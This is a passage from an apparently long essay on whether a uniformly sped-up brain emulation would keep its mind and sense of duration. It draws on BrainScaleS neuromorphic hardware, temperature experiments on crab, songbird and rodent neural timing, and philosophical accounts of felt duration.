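These are minimum values, because transistors add noise too. But differences between supposedly identical circuits matter much more. After calibration, the thresholds on Schmidt's wafer still varied by about 1.1 millivolts on the model's scale, hundreds of times the thermal noise. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that the BrainScaleS engineers used large currents to make the analog circuits more precise. Those currents also make the circuits faster, so the speed is partly a by-product of making them precise.

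Noise should matter to functionalists because it can make a neuron near its threshold fire when the original would have stayed silent, taking the system through different states. Noise would also change the probabilities from which integrated information theory calculates Φ. But a designer can keep noise small relative to the signal, and its size depends on how small the parts are, not on how fast they run. Noise therefore gives little support to the view that a mind needs particular physical rates.

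### Energy and power

Charging a capacitor to a voltage V stores an energy of:

E = ½ · C · V²

The formula contains no duration. If a brain's events cost the same energy as before but happen k times as often, its power consumption rises by the same factor:

P_fast = k · P_slow

A human brain uses about 20 watts. At k = 1,000 it would use 20 kilowatts, as much as eight electric ovens. The energy per thought would not change. A day of model time would still take about 1.7 megajoules, but the brain would use that energy in 86 seconds.

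Without cooling, a 1.4-kilogram brain that produced 20 kilowatts would warm by about four degrees per second. The blood that cools it would have to flow a thousand times faster, at more than 12 litres per second. Since the blood's viscosity would stay the same, its Reynolds number would be a thousand times higher, and the normally smooth flow through the arteries would become turbulent. Speeding up the whole brain uniformly would therefore require changing its fluids as well as speeding up the neurons and the heart.

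A designer can save energy by shrinking the capacitors, but only by accepting more noise. The two formulas combine to give:

(V / V_noise)² = 2E / (k_B · T)

At a fixed temperature, keeping the same ratio of signal to thermal noise takes the same energy per signal at any speed, so the power has to rise with k. Each signal could use much less energy, though. Raising a 200-picofarad membrane by 15 millivolts stores more than five million times k_B · T, and the signal is more than 3,000 times larger than the thermal noise.

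Real machines use far more energy than these minimum values. Schmidt and colleagues estimate that BrainScaleS-1 used less than 0.012 microjoules per synaptic event in the cortical model, compared with 0.048 for the fastest digital system in their comparison and 0.48 for NEST. They assumed the entire wafer system drew its maximum of 2 kilowatts, and expect the true figure to be considerably lower. Because they divided a fixed power by the number of events per second, their method would give twice the energy per event for a wafer running at half the speed. A machine that draws some power just by being switched on uses less of that energy per second of model time when it runs faster.

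Suppose a machine had as many synapses as a human brain, about 150 trillion, and each handled one spike per second of model time. At 0.012 microjoules per synaptic event, it would use 1.8 megajoules per model second. At k = 1,000 that comes to 1.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of two nuclear reactors.

For functionalists, these differences are only an engineering problem, because a machine table doesn't specify power use. On Dennett's view, they would matter only if the creature could not find enough fuel. If its world sped up too, it would eat as much per day of model time as before, but in the ordinary world it would have to find a thousand days' food every day. Those who tie experience to metabolism, as Seth does, could object that the sped-up tissue uses a thousand times the power, but they would have to explain why experience depends on energy per second of clock time, since the energy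 used per spike and per hour of model time would be unchanged.

### Signal speed

A signal's delay is the distance it travels divided by its speed, so if distances stay the same and every delay has to be k times shorter, every signal has to travel k times faster. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, might conduct them over 15 centimetres at 10 metres per second, which takes 15 milliseconds. At k = 1,000, the spike would have to arrive in 15 microseconds, which requires a speed of 10,000 metres per second. The fastest human axons conduct spikes at roughly 100 metres per second.

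Speeding up the membrane alone would not speed up the spike by the same factor, because an axon's speed also depends on how easily current flows through the fluid inside it. If every process in the membrane ran a thousand times faster but the fluid stayed the same, the spike would travel only √1,000, or about 32, times faster. It would then take almost half a second of model time to cover the 15 centimetres, which would badly disrupt signal timing in a brain that relied on the original delay.

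Electronic signals travel much faster, at about half the speed of light in a cable, so they could cover more than two kilometres in 15 microseconds. An emulator running at k = 1,000 could fill a large building and still keep its delays short enough.

In practice, most of the delay comes from the circuits that handle the spikes. On the BrainScaleS-1 wafer, Schmidt measured a minimum delay of about 60 nanoseconds, or 0.6 milliseconds of model time. Each circuit that refreshes the signal between chips adds a small amount. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) describes the separate network that carries spikes off the wafer in packets. An emulated brain spread over many wafers would also be subject to that network's delays.

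Users cannot set the delay of an individual connection on the wafer, because it depends on where the two neurons are. In the original cortical model, spikes take an average of 1.5 milliseconds to arrive from excitatory neurons, which push other neurons towards their thresholds, and 0.8 milliseconds from inhibitory neurons, which push them away. The wafer does not have separate delays for the two types, and Schmidt expected an average of about 1 millisecond for both. In simulations with identical neurons, longer average delays made the neurons fire more in step. When the neurons differed from one another as much as the wafer's circuits do, longer delays had little of this effect until the average approached 2 milliseconds, which is how long a neuron in the model pauses after each spike.

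The electronics can also force simultaneous spikes to arrive one after another. Schemmel and colleagues report that each row of synapses on BrainScaleS-2 accepts one spike every 8 nanoseconds. At k = 1,000, that is 8 microseconds of model time, which hardly matters. If the neurons ran 100,000 times faster than biology and the rows did not speed up, the wait would be 0.8 milliseconds of model time, almost as long as a spike lasts in the brain.

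Functionalists and people who emphasise coincidence, such as Bennett, have reason to worry about delays, because late spikes change which inputs add up and therefore which neurons fire. But a designer can usually compensate by storing signals that arrive too early, or by shortening the wires or lowering k if they arrive too late.

### Electric and magnetic fields

Engineers who test antennas on small models follow two rules. If the model works at k times the original frequency, all its lengths must be k times shorter, and its materials must conduct electricity k times better. The rules come from two dimensionless ratios:

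L · f / c and σ / (f · ε)

The speed of light c doesn't change, so if the frequency f rises by a factor of k, the length L must fall by the same factor. If a material's permittivity ε, which measures how well it stores charge, also stays the same, its conductivity σ must rise by a factor of k.

The rule for conductivity is closely related to the rule for neurons, because the time constant of a flat piece of membrane, C/g, equals ε/σ whatever its area or thickness. Raising the conductivity therefore makes the membrane respond faster. A complete scale model would need higher conductivity everywhere, including in the fluid inside and around the neurons.

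A brain cannot follow the rule about length. At k = 1,000, a brain 15 centimetres across would shrink to 0.15 millimetres. The synaptic gap between neurons, about 20 nanometres wide, would shrink to 0.02 nanometres, a fifth of the width of an atom.

The first ratio barely affects the pattern of the brain's electric field, because the wavelengths involved are far longer than a brain. A 30-hertz brain rhythm corresponds to an electromagnetic wavelength of 10,000 kilometres in empty space. At k = 1,000, the wavelength is still 10 kilometres, so the brain can keep its size.

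If the brain keeps its size and voltages but its materials conduct a thousand times better, its currents and the magnetic field they produce become a thousand times stronger, while the electric field stays the same. The table compares this brain with a complete scale model at the same voltages.

| | Same size, 1,000 times the conductivity | 1,000 times smaller, 1,000 times the conductivity |
|---|---|---|
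| Width of the brain | 15 centimetres | 0.15 millimetres |
| Thermal noise | Unchanged | 32 times larger |
| Energy per event | Unchanged | 1,000 times smaller |
| Power | 20 kilowatts | 20 watts |
| Signal speed required | 1,000 times higher | Unchanged |
| Magnetic field relative to electric field | 1,000 times stronger | Unchanged |

The small brain keeps the balance between its fields but has more noise, and it would have to get rid of 20 watts of heat from a volume the size of a grain of fine sand. The large brain keeps the noise constant but needs much more power and much faster signals.

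A functionalist would care about the fields only if they influence which neurons fire. The fields matter more to people who identify experience with the brain's electromagnetic field, but the change in the magnetic field is small. Outside the head, the brain's magnetic field is about 100 femtoteslas. Even a thousand times stronger, it would be about 500,000 times weaker than the Earth's field, in which people turn their heads without any obvious effect on their experience. Someone who holds this view could object that the Earth's field lacks the brain's intricate pattern. But the sped-up brain would have the same pattern, only stronger, so they would need to explain why the magnetic field's strength relative to the electric field matters.

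### A year of cortex in 53 minutes

Working hardware also departs from uniform rescaling in more ordinary ways. The cortical model that ran for more than a year of model time on BrainScaleS-1 represents the tissue under one square millimetre of the brain's surface. It has four layers, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory population, and its connection probabilities come mainly from measurements in rats and cats.

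When Schmidt cut the model to a tenth of its neurons, each remaining neuron kept only about a tenth of its inputs, and he made those connections ten times stronger to compensate. Even then, about a fifth of the connections did not fit on the wafer. The losses were uneven, and the pathway from the inhibitory neurons of layer 5 to the excitatory neurons of layer 4 lost 69 percent. A constant push towards the threshold replaced the random spikes that the model receives from the rest of the brain.

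The synapses departed most clearly from uniform rescaling. In the original model, the membrane's time constant is 10 milliseconds and the synapse's is 0.5 milliseconds. At k = 10,000, these should become 1 microsecond and 50 nanoseconds, but the synapse circuits could not be set that fast. Schmidt lengthened the synaptic time constant to 2.2 milliseconds of model time, or 220 nanoseconds on the chip. The membranes therefore ran 10,000 times faster than in the original but the synapses only about 2,300 times faster, which raised the ratio of the synaptic to the membrane time constant from 0.05 to 0.22.

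Schmidt compensated by weakening each synapse in proportion, so that a spike's total effect stayed about the same but lasted longer. By the formula for a spike's peak effect, each spike now raised the voltage by about a quarter less. In a simulation with the longer time constant, the excitatory neurons in layer 5 fired more in step, almost reaching the limit Schmidt had set for unsynchronised activity. In principle, a lower speed would have avoided the mismatch. The wafer's acceleration factor can be as low as 1,000, and at about 2,300 the synaptic time constants could have kept their original ratio to those of the membranes, though the year would then have taken almost four hours.

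Schmidt also built the lost connections and the measured delays into a NEST simulation and compared it with the wafer. The table gives average firing rates in spikes per second of model time.

| Population | Original model, simulated | Adapted model, simulated | Adapted model on the wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3, excitatory | 0.85 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Layers 2 and 3, inhibitory | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
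| Layer 4, excitatory | 4.5 | 38 | 15 |
| Layer 4, inhibitory | 6.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Layer 5, excitatory | 7.7 | 5.4 | 5 |
| Layer 5, inhibitory | 9.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Layer 6, excitatory | 1.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Layer 6, inhibitory | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

Schmidt and colleagues describe the wafer's firing behaviour as comparable to the simulation's. This is fair for most populations, but the agreement is partly the result of fitting. The excitatory synapses were too weak for Schmidt to measure their strength on the wafer, so he chose the strength that made the simulation's firing rates best match the wafer's. The inhibitory synapses provide better evidence because he could calibrate them separately, and the match was best when the simulation used about the same inhibitory strength as the wafer.

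Firing rates were lower on the wafer than in the adapted simulation in every population, mainly because a small share of neurons fired very fast in the simulation. Schmidt attributes the difference to saturation. A synaptic input circuit can pass on only a limited current, so extra spikes eventually have little effect. Connecting several circuits to form one neuron raises the limit, but Schmidt stopped at eight because the resistance between them keeps larger groups from behaving like a single membrane.

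Saturation was more obvious in another network the team ran on the wafer, which had 2,083 randomly connected neurons. It behaved much like its simulation at low rates but departed from it once the neurons averaged more than about 30 to 50 spikes per second of model time. The wafer still delivered spikes at average rates of up to 250 per second, so the limit was in how strongly the neurons could respond to their inputs. The team considers such high average rates biologically implausible.

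The cortical network's firing rates were still similar after 53 minutes, or about 368 days of model time, which shows that the analog circuits did not drift enough to disrupt the network. But the connection strengths were fixed and the longest time constant in the neurons was 10 milliseconds, so activity at one point in the run could not have affected activity months later in model time.

The comparisons between wafer and simulation also concern averages, such as how often the neurons fired, how irregularly, and how synchronously. They don't show that the same neurons fired in the same order, which the functionalist's argument requires. Chalmers suggests a weaker requirement, that a copy need only stay within the range of the brain's own noise. But the excitatory neurons in layer 4 fired more than three times as often on the wafer as in the original model, which is a large difference. Speed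 was not the main cause, since the same population fired even more often in the NEST simulation, which had the same missing connections but no acceleration.

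## Neural timescales that have to change together

Schmidt's simulated patch of cortex behaved much the same after a year of model time as at the start, partly because it had no slow processes. A real brain also relies on processes that take seconds, hours or days, and uniform rescaling would have to speed up all of them by the same factor.

The fastest processes are the spike and the current it causes at a synapse. A neuron that keeps firing becomes harder to excite for a while, which is called adaptation. Several spikes in quick succession can weaken or strengthen a synapse for up to a few seconds, which is called short-term plasticity. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if its spikes tend to arrive just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if they arrive just after. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, spread through the tissue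 and change how large groups of neurons respond and learn.

For a memory to last longer than a few hours, neurons usually have to switch on genes and make new proteins, a process called consolidation. Neurons strengthen all their synapses after being too quiet for a day or so and weaken them after being too active, a process called homeostatic regulation that keeps their firing within bounds. Sleep and the internal 24-hour clock affect all of these processes. The durations in the table are rough.

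| Process | Typical duration in a brain | At k = 1,000 | Accelerated chips that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond | All |
| Synaptic current | 2 to 100 milliseconds | 2 to 100 microseconds | All |
| Adaptation | 0.1 to several seconds | 0.1 to several milliseconds | BrainScaleS-1 and BrainScaleS-2 |
| Short-term plasticity | 0.1 to several seconds | 0.1 to several milliseconds | All |
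| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | Spikes up to about 50 milliseconds apart | Up to about 50 microseconds apart | All, but programmable only on BrainScaleS-2 |
| Neuromodulators | Seconds to minutes | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | Programs on BrainScaleS-2 can stand in for them |
| Gene expression and consolidation | Hours to days | Seconds to minutes | A single synapse on BrainScaleS-2 |
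| Homeostatic regulation | Hours to days | Seconds to minutes | Programs on BrainScaleS-2 |
| Sleep and circadian rhythm | 24 hours | 86 seconds | No dedicated circuits |

Some mismatches would show much sooner than others. Suppose every process in a brain ran a thousand times faster except its 24-hour clock. In the first minute of model time, the original brain's clock would advance by less than a tenth of one percent of its cycle, so it would hardly matter that the fast brain's clock had barely moved. The mismatch would start to matter after 16 hours of model time, when the original brain would be getting sleepy. The fast brain's clock would keep it awake for 16,000 hours of model time, or almost two years. If only the synapses kept biological time, the wrong neurons would fire within the first few milliseconds.

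### Slow processes on a fast chip

Spikey and BrainScaleS-1 had circuits for spike-timing-dependent plasticity, but the rule was built into the hardware, according to *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020). Schemmel and colleagues regarded this as a weakness from the start of the BrainScaleS project. They could not fix it on BrainScaleS-1 because the digital logic would have taken too much space from the neurons and synapses. The smaller transistors of BrainScaleS-2 left room for two processors, one for each half of the chip. The processors handle the slow processes while analog circuits handle the fast ones, which the Heidelberg group calls hybrid plasticity.

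Each synapse circuit contains a sensor that measures the time between an incoming spike and a spike of the receiving neuron. A wire from the neuron runs past all its synapses so the sensors can register when it fires. The sensors accumulate their measurements as voltages while the network runs. Converters along the edge of the array turn these voltages into numbers, many synapses at a time. A processor reads the numbers, and its program calculates new weights and writes them into the synapses' memory, where each weight is a whole number from 0 to 63. The new weight applies from the next spike onwards.

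*Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware* (Spilger, 2024) explains that an ordinary program, running at the same time as the analog network, decides whether to change a weight and by how much. The program can therefore use signals from outside the synapse. In the Pong experiment, it multiplied each synapse's measurement by the difference between the latest reward and the recent average, so a single number played the role of a neuromodulator such as dopamine.

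Billaudelle and colleagues also used the processors to rewire a network that learned to tell iris flowers apart by their petals. Their rule strengthened synapses whose spikes coincided with the right answer, restrained neurons that fired too much, and added random changes. Periodically, it removed the weakest synapses and reconnected them to other inputs at random. Each output neuron could receive only 6 to 24 of the 48 inputs at once, but the network still classified the flowers almost perfectly.

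Consolidation is harder because it links spikes to changes that take hours. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) implements one theory of consolidation, synaptic tagging and capture, for a single synapse on BrainScaleS-2. In this theory, spikes raise the level of calcium at the synapse. A moderate level weakens the synapse and a high level strengthens it, but either change fades unless proteins stabilise it. A large enough change leaves a chemical tag on the synapse, and a still larger one makes the neuron produce the proteins. If they reach the synapse while it still has its tag, the change becomes lasting.

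The team represented calcium with the chip's adaptation circuits, which also jump at each spike and then decay. Every 50 microseconds, or 50 milliseconds of model time, a processor read the calcium level and updated the weight, the proteins and the lasting change. The original simulation of the theory used steps of 0.2 milliseconds of model time, which were too short for the processor to match. Steps longer than 100 microseconds, or 100 milliseconds of model time, distorted the results. At k = 10,000, a step of 50 microseconds would cover half a second of model time, five times that limit, so the processor would have to be much faster to keep up with the calcium using the same method.

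The slow variables caused a different problem, because the processor stores them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose the protein level is 200 and decays with a time constant of an hour, or 3.6 seconds on the chip. In one 50-microsecond step it should fall by about 0.003, which rounds to zero, so the proteins would never decay. The program instead subtracts 1 with a probability of 0.3 percent at each step, which gives the right decay on average.

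Atoui and colleagues tested strong and weak versions of two stimulation patterns, one that strengthens synapses and one that weakens them. Averaged over 100 trials, the chip's weights closely matched those in a simulation with the same 50-millisecond steps. But the researchers left out signal delays and random fluctuations in the weight, and kept the synapse too weak to make its neuron fire. A network of such synapses would also have to share the two processors.

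Because a program calculates the slow processes, the chip is an emulator with a numerical simulation attached. Its voltages change smoothly, but its weights change in steps. Someone who thinks that only an emulator could preserve a mind would have to decide whether the weights also need to change smoothly. The weights of real synapses change very little in 50 milliseconds, so it is hard to see why the chip's weights would need to.

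### A learning rule that keeps biological time

Suppose an engineer speeds up a network a thousandfold but leaves the plasticity rule at its original speed. In the slow network, two neurons each fire 30 times a second, and the second always fires 5 milliseconds after the first, so the synapse from the first to the second should get stronger. Each pair of spikes changes the synapse by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the gap between them, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The table gives the total effect of all the pairs, in arbitrary units per spike.

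| | Slow network | Fast network, fast rule | Fast network, slow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval between a neuron's spikes | 33 milliseconds | 33 microseconds | 33 microseconds |
| Time constant of the rule | 20 milliseconds | 20 microseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Strengthening | 0.96 | 0.96 | 600.35 |
| Weakening | 0.30 | 0.30 | 599.65 |
| Net change | +0.66 | +0.66 | +0.70 |

The nearly correct net change in the last column is a tiny difference between two large numbers, because the slow rule pairs each spike in the fast network with hundreds of others, half of them in the wrong order. If weakening were 1 percent stronger than strengthening, the slow network would still strengthen the synapse by about 0.66, but the fast network with the slow rule would weaken it by 5.3. Real synapses and analog circuits are not balanced to within 1 percent, so the fast network would very quickly learn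 something unrelated to the order of the spikes.

Leaving memory decay at biological speed causes a different failure, in which synapses reach their maximum weight and cannot strengthen further. Suppose practice adds 10 units an hour to a synapse's weight, and the weight fades with a time constant of two hours. The gains and losses balance at 20 units. If everything else runs a thousand times faster, the time constant becomes 2,000 hours of model time and the balance moves to 20,000 units. On BrainScaleS-2, the weight would hit its maximum of 63 after about six hours of model time, or 23 seconds of real time.

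The network could also forget too much. In the theory that Atoui and colleagues used, proteins have to arrive before the tag disappears. If the tag fades after two hours of model time, it lasts only about seven seconds in real time. Proteins that take an ordinary hour to make would arrive far too late, and no memory would last.

### Warming a crab's stomach

Warming or cooling a living brain changes the speed of its processes, a little like turning Suber's knob. A process's Q10 is the factor by which its rate increases when the temperature rises by 10 degrees Celsius. Q10 is around 2 for many biological processes, but for ion channels, the pores that let charge through the membrane, it ranges from 1.5 to almost 100. Warming a brain therefore speeds up some of its processes more than others.

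The Jonah crab has to cope with this, as it can experience temperatures from 8 to 24 degrees in a single summer day. Tang, Goeritz and colleagues studied the neurons that control how its stomach filters food (*Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, 2010). Three groups of neurons fire in turn, and the cycle repeats about once a second. They removed this part of the nervous system from seven crabs, kept it alive in a dish and gradually warmed it from 7 to 23 degrees.

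The rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each group of neurons still started and stopped firing at the same fraction of the cycle. When the team stretched the recordings so that all cycles had the same length, the voltages at 7, 11 and 19 degrees were very similar. The components behind those voltages sped up or grew by quite different factors. The table gives values for one neuron that fires after other neurons stop inhibiting it. Two of its currents compete: one hastens its next spike and the other delays it.

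| | Q10 | Factor from 7 to 23 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the rhythm | 2.32 | 3.8 |
| Start and end of firing, as fractions of the cycle | 0.94 to 1.04 | About 1 |
| Conductance of the resting membrane | 1.56 | 2.0 |
| Inhibitory synaptic current | 2.29 | 3.8 |
| Rate at which the hastening current turns on | 3.36 | 7.0 |
| Rate at which the delaying current turns on | 3.00 | 5.8 |
| Rate at which the delaying current turns off | 3.78 | 8.4 |

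Tang and colleagues think the timing is preserved because processes with opposite effects have similar Q10s. If the hastening and delaying currents both speed up about sevenfold, the timing errors they cause largely cancel.

Such a balance is not automatic. The team simulated 1,270 neurons that all fired in regular bursts at 23.5 degrees but had different mixtures of channels. They gave every channel's opening and closing rates a Q10 of 2 and lowered the temperature to 7 degrees. Only 60.5 percent of the neurons kept bursting at every temperature and sped up steadily as they warmed. The others stopped bursting at some temperatures or slowed down as they warmed. Although all the channels changed speed together, the maximum conductances stayed constant, so the simulations did not rescale the neurons uniformly. In another set of 1,304 simulated neurons, the timing was most stable when the Q10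 of the neuron's own currents was close to the Q10 of the rhythm.

Later experiments disturbed the balance directly. Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response to Temperature*, blocked the hastening current with caesium and warmed the neurons from 11 to 21 degrees. The rhythm sped up less than usual, with a Q10 of about 1.35 instead of 1.75, and the timing of some neurons shifted as the temperature rose. The frequency dropped at first during warming.

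A neural circuit can also cope worse with heat when only part of the nervous system warms. A slower rhythm moves the teeth in the crab's stomach, and *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* reports that its coupling to the filtering rhythm can survive changes in temperature. But in the experiments in *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits*, researchers heated only the cluster of neurons that generates both rhythms and left the clusters that send it signals cool. The tooth rhythm no longer sped up with warming, and from 13 degrees upward one of its main neurons fired for a smaller share of each cycle.

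Circadian clocks keep nearly the same period at different temperatures, so warming an animal would speed up its neurons but not its sense of day and night. This is useful to the animal, because the length of a day does not depend on the animal's temperature. It also means that warming a brain cannot speed up everything in it by even roughly the same factor.

### Slowing down a song

Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, cooled single brain areas in zebra finches. A male's song repeats a sequence of sounds that lasts half a second to a second and varies in length by only about 1 percent. The area HVC sends signals to another area, RA, which drives the neurons that control the voice. Long and Fee fitted a tiny electric cooler over HVC on both sides of the brain and recorded the birds singing with HVC at different temperatures.

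All ten birds sang more slowly, with songs up to 45 percent longer, while the sounds themselves hardly changed. The song lengthened by about 2.8 percent per degree, almost linearly up to 6.5 degrees of cooling. Syllables, the details within them and the intervals between repetitions all stretched by similar amounts. The silences between syllables stretched slightly more than the syllables, by a median of about 12 percent, so even here the scaling was not quite uniform.

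Cooling RA by 10 degrees had no detectable effect on the song's timing once Long and Fee had corrected for the slight cooling of HVC that came with it. Cooling did slow the spontaneous firing of RA neurons, by a factor of 2.5 in anaesthetised birds. The song's timing was probably unchanged because neurons in HVC set it by firing one after another, while RA and the vocal muscles follow quickly enough at either temperature. A part that only follows another can run at the wrong speed without much harm, provided it is still fast enough.

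The birds also sang normal sounds when Long and Fee cooled HVC on only one side of the brain. The song's speed was between normal and the speed with both sides cooled. Some parts of the song stretched when the left side was cold and others when the right side was. The two sides apparently take turns setting the pace and resynchronize during the song.

In canaries, scaling breaks down sooner. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* describes seven males whose songs stretched when researchers cooled HVC by up to 5 degrees. With further cooling, many complex syllables broke into shorter pieces. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* reproduces this in simulation by assuming that cooling lengthens the bursts of activity in HVC and delays the signals that return to it from elsewhere in the brain. Beyond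 a certain point, the timing of the slow and fast parts of the loop no longer matches, and the song's pattern changes.

Small changes of this kind also happen without an electric cooler. A finch sings faster to a female than when it is alone, and *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo* attributes variations in tempo to changes in brain temperature.

### Stretching one process and not the others

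Brains can also speed up or slow down an activity without changing temperature. In *Flexible timing by temporal scaling of cortical responses*, Wang, Narain and colleagues (2017) trained two monkeys to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds after a flash before moving their eyes or pressing a button. A coloured shape told them which interval to produce. The team recorded 416 neurons in the medial frontal cortex, an area involved in starting and coordinating movements. Silencing this area with a drug made the monkeys' timing worse.

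Each neuron's firing rose and fell in its own way during the wait. On long trials, most neurons followed roughly the same pattern as on short ones, but more slowly. Their speed also varied in this way when a monkey was accidentally early or late. The speed of most of the population's activity predicted the length of the wait well. But one of the three largest components of that activity hardly stretched, and neither did the activity of many neurons in the thalamus, a deeper brain structure that sends signals to this area.

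The team trained an artificial network on the same task to see how this change of pace could work. A stronger steady input pushed its neurons towards their maximum response, where they reacted less to one another, so the network's activity evolved more slowly even though the neurons' own time constants stayed the same. If the monkeys' brains work this way, healthy brains routinely slow one pattern of activity, here by a factor of almost two, while spikes and synapses keep their usual speed. Uniform rescaling would slow all of them together.

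Later recordings in other animals showed a similar mixture. In *Distributed coding of duration in rodent prefrontal cortex during time reproduction*, the activity of 1,766 neurons appeared to scale with the duration the rodents had to reproduce. *Medium Spiny Neurons Mediate Timing Perception in Coordination with Prefrontal Neurons* divides the neurons that monkeys use to judge durations into "absolute coding" and "scalar coding" types.

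These recordings don't prove that the pace of the activity causes the judgement, but *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision* (2023) provides stronger evidence, from rats. The experimenters warmed or cooled the striatum, a region deep in the brain that includes one of the areas where Wang and colleagues had found scaling. The rats heard two tones and judged whether the gap between them was longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2023), cooling slowed the pattern of activity without disrupting it, and cooled rats were more likely to call an interval short, while warmed rats were more likely to call it long. The rats' movements did not speed up or slow down in the same way.

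### How much mismatch a mind could tolerate

These experiments give no single limit on how unevenly a brain could speed up. The crab's rhythm kept its timing although some of its components sped up four times as much as others, because their effects offset one another. The finch's song hardly depended on the speed of RA. The rat's judgement shifted as soon as the striatum changed speed, because the external tones did not change speed with it. Predicting whether a function would survive requires knowing which processes set its pace, which follow that pace and which offset one another.

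The living circuits also changed speed by a factor of four at most. In the crab, the resting membrane sped up by only about the square root of the rhythm's speedup. If that relation held until the rhythm ran a thousand times faster, the membrane would be only about 38 times faster, and the remaining currents would be very unlikely to compensate. Engineers don't have to rely on such compensation, because they can set each time constant separately. But they have to know about every process that matters, including those that take days to have a visible effect.

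People whose body temperature falls to about 28 degrees are usually unconscious, but cooling changes the ratios between the rates of neural processes as well as slowing them. Nine degrees of cooling slows a process with a Q10 of 2 by a factor of 1.9 and one with a Q10 of 3 by a factor of 2.7, which changes the ratio between their rates by 44 percent. The unconsciousness could result from the changed ratios, the lower speed or the failure of other organs, so it does not support the view that a mind needs particular physical rates, such as a minimum speed.

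No one knows which neural functions a mind requires, or how precisely each has to work. People with severe amnesia cannot form lasting memories, but they still see, feel and hold conversations. A fast brain might therefore well have a mind even if gene expression, a slow process that lasting memory depends on, still ran at its normal biological speed. For the first few minutes of model time, the fast brain could go through nearly the same states as the slow one. After a day of model time, it would not remember its morning as the slow brain would.

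## What determines how long an experience lasts for its subject

The accelerated subject described earlier, who reports a five-minute toothache after 0.3 seconds, is expressing a belief about time, and such beliefs are often wrong. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen distinguishes judged duration, which is a matter of belief, from felt duration, the conscious experience of time passing at a certain rate. Someone might have a pain for six minutes and always believe that it lasted five. Her belief doesn't shorten the pain or change how it felt.

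Psychologists usually measure how long people judge something to have lasted, but some have also asked how fast time seemed to pass. In experiments by Sylvie Droit-Volet, John Wearden and others, which Mogensen discusses, people's answers were unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound lasted, at least for sounds of up to half a minute. For longer periods, the two were related. Answers about the speed of time are also hard to interpret. Wearden suspects that many people who say time flew by have only looked at a clock and found it later than they thought.

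### Quickly and Slowly

In *Subjective Duration*, Lee (2013) asks what felt duration is by imagining two people called Quickly and Slowly. A one-second tone seems as long to Slowly as a two-second tone does to Quickly, and the same goes for every other duration and speed that both can perceive. The names describe how fast the world appears to move to each of them. Since events seem to take longer to Slowly, her brain probably runs faster.

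Neither of them is mistaken, because both have senses that work as they should. Lee suggests that people may perceive durations relative to the pace of processes in their own heads, much as they may perceive sizes relative to their own bodies. An emulated person running at k = 1,000 in the ordinary world would then be like Slowly, but with a factor of a thousand instead of two.

If Slowly has always been this way, though, nothing seems slow to her. People say that time is dragging when it seems to pass more slowly than usual, and a human, a hummingbird and a fast emulation would each find their own pace normal. Mogensen therefore proposes identifying what changes within one person when time seems to slow down, and then comparing its normal level across minds. Philosophers disagree about what changes.

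Their accounts can be compared on a simple case. A pedestrian waits at a traffic light that stays red for a minute. If her brain, her body and the whole street run a thousand times faster, the light changes after 60 milliseconds. If only her brain speeds up, the light stays red for an ordinary minute, in which her brain goes through what would normally be 16 hours and 40 minutes of activity.

### Clock time

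On the simplest account, an experience lasts for the time a clock measures. The wait then lasts 60 milliseconds in the fast street, although the pedestrian would insist that it took a minute. In the ordinary street it lasts a minute, although it would seem to her like most of a day.

In *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, Phillips (2013) considers the experience of hearing a singer hold a long note. It is natural to say that the experience lasted as long as the note seemed to. Phillips calls this principle matching. It is hard to fault at normal speed, but accidents pose a problem for it. Suppose a climber falls for one second, and the fall seems to her to last ten. If her experience had to last as long as the fall seemed to, nine seconds of it would come after she hit the ground, when she might be unconscious.

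The pedestrian in the fast street is a more extreme version of the climber. If she perceives the wait as lasting a full minute, matching requires a minute of experience, but her brain finishes processing the red light in 60 milliseconds. Defenders of matching must therefore deny that she perceives the wait as a minute in any absolute sense, as Phillips does for the climber.

Clock time would also matter if experiences had a minimum length that was the same for every mind, since a fast enough brain might then pass through its states too quickly to have any experiences. Such a minimum seems plausible because neurons need time to fire, but Builes and Impagnatiello argue in *Experience and Time* that there is none. They imagine two identical people staring at identical red walls. Directly after noon, a bomb destroys one of them. Both are surely conscious at noon, since the same things have happened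 to both up to then. So whether someone is conscious now cannot depend entirely on what happens next.

If experiences last at least L, then anyone conscious at noon must be having one that began at least L earlier. But then she was also conscious at that earlier moment, so by the same reasoning she was conscious at least another L before that, and so on without end. Nobody has been conscious forever, so Builes and Impagnatiello reject the minimum. Phillips and some other philosophers hold views that conflict with their premise about the future. The minimum they reject applies only to human beings as they are, and they leave open what experiences other creatures could have. If L came from the time neurons take to fire, it would shrink along with that time in a faster brain.

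### The pace of thought

Phillips thinks people perceive how long outside events last relative to what is going on in their own minds. Besides seeing and hearing, a waking person is nearly always thinking, imagining or remembering something. If the falling climber has far more thoughts than usual in one second, the fall seems drawn out, but she doesn't perceive it as ten seconds long. That figure comes from a judgement that relies on memory. Valtteri Arstila, who published a similar account in 2012, thinks people notice their own speed indirectly, for example by how often they can shift attention or start a new action.

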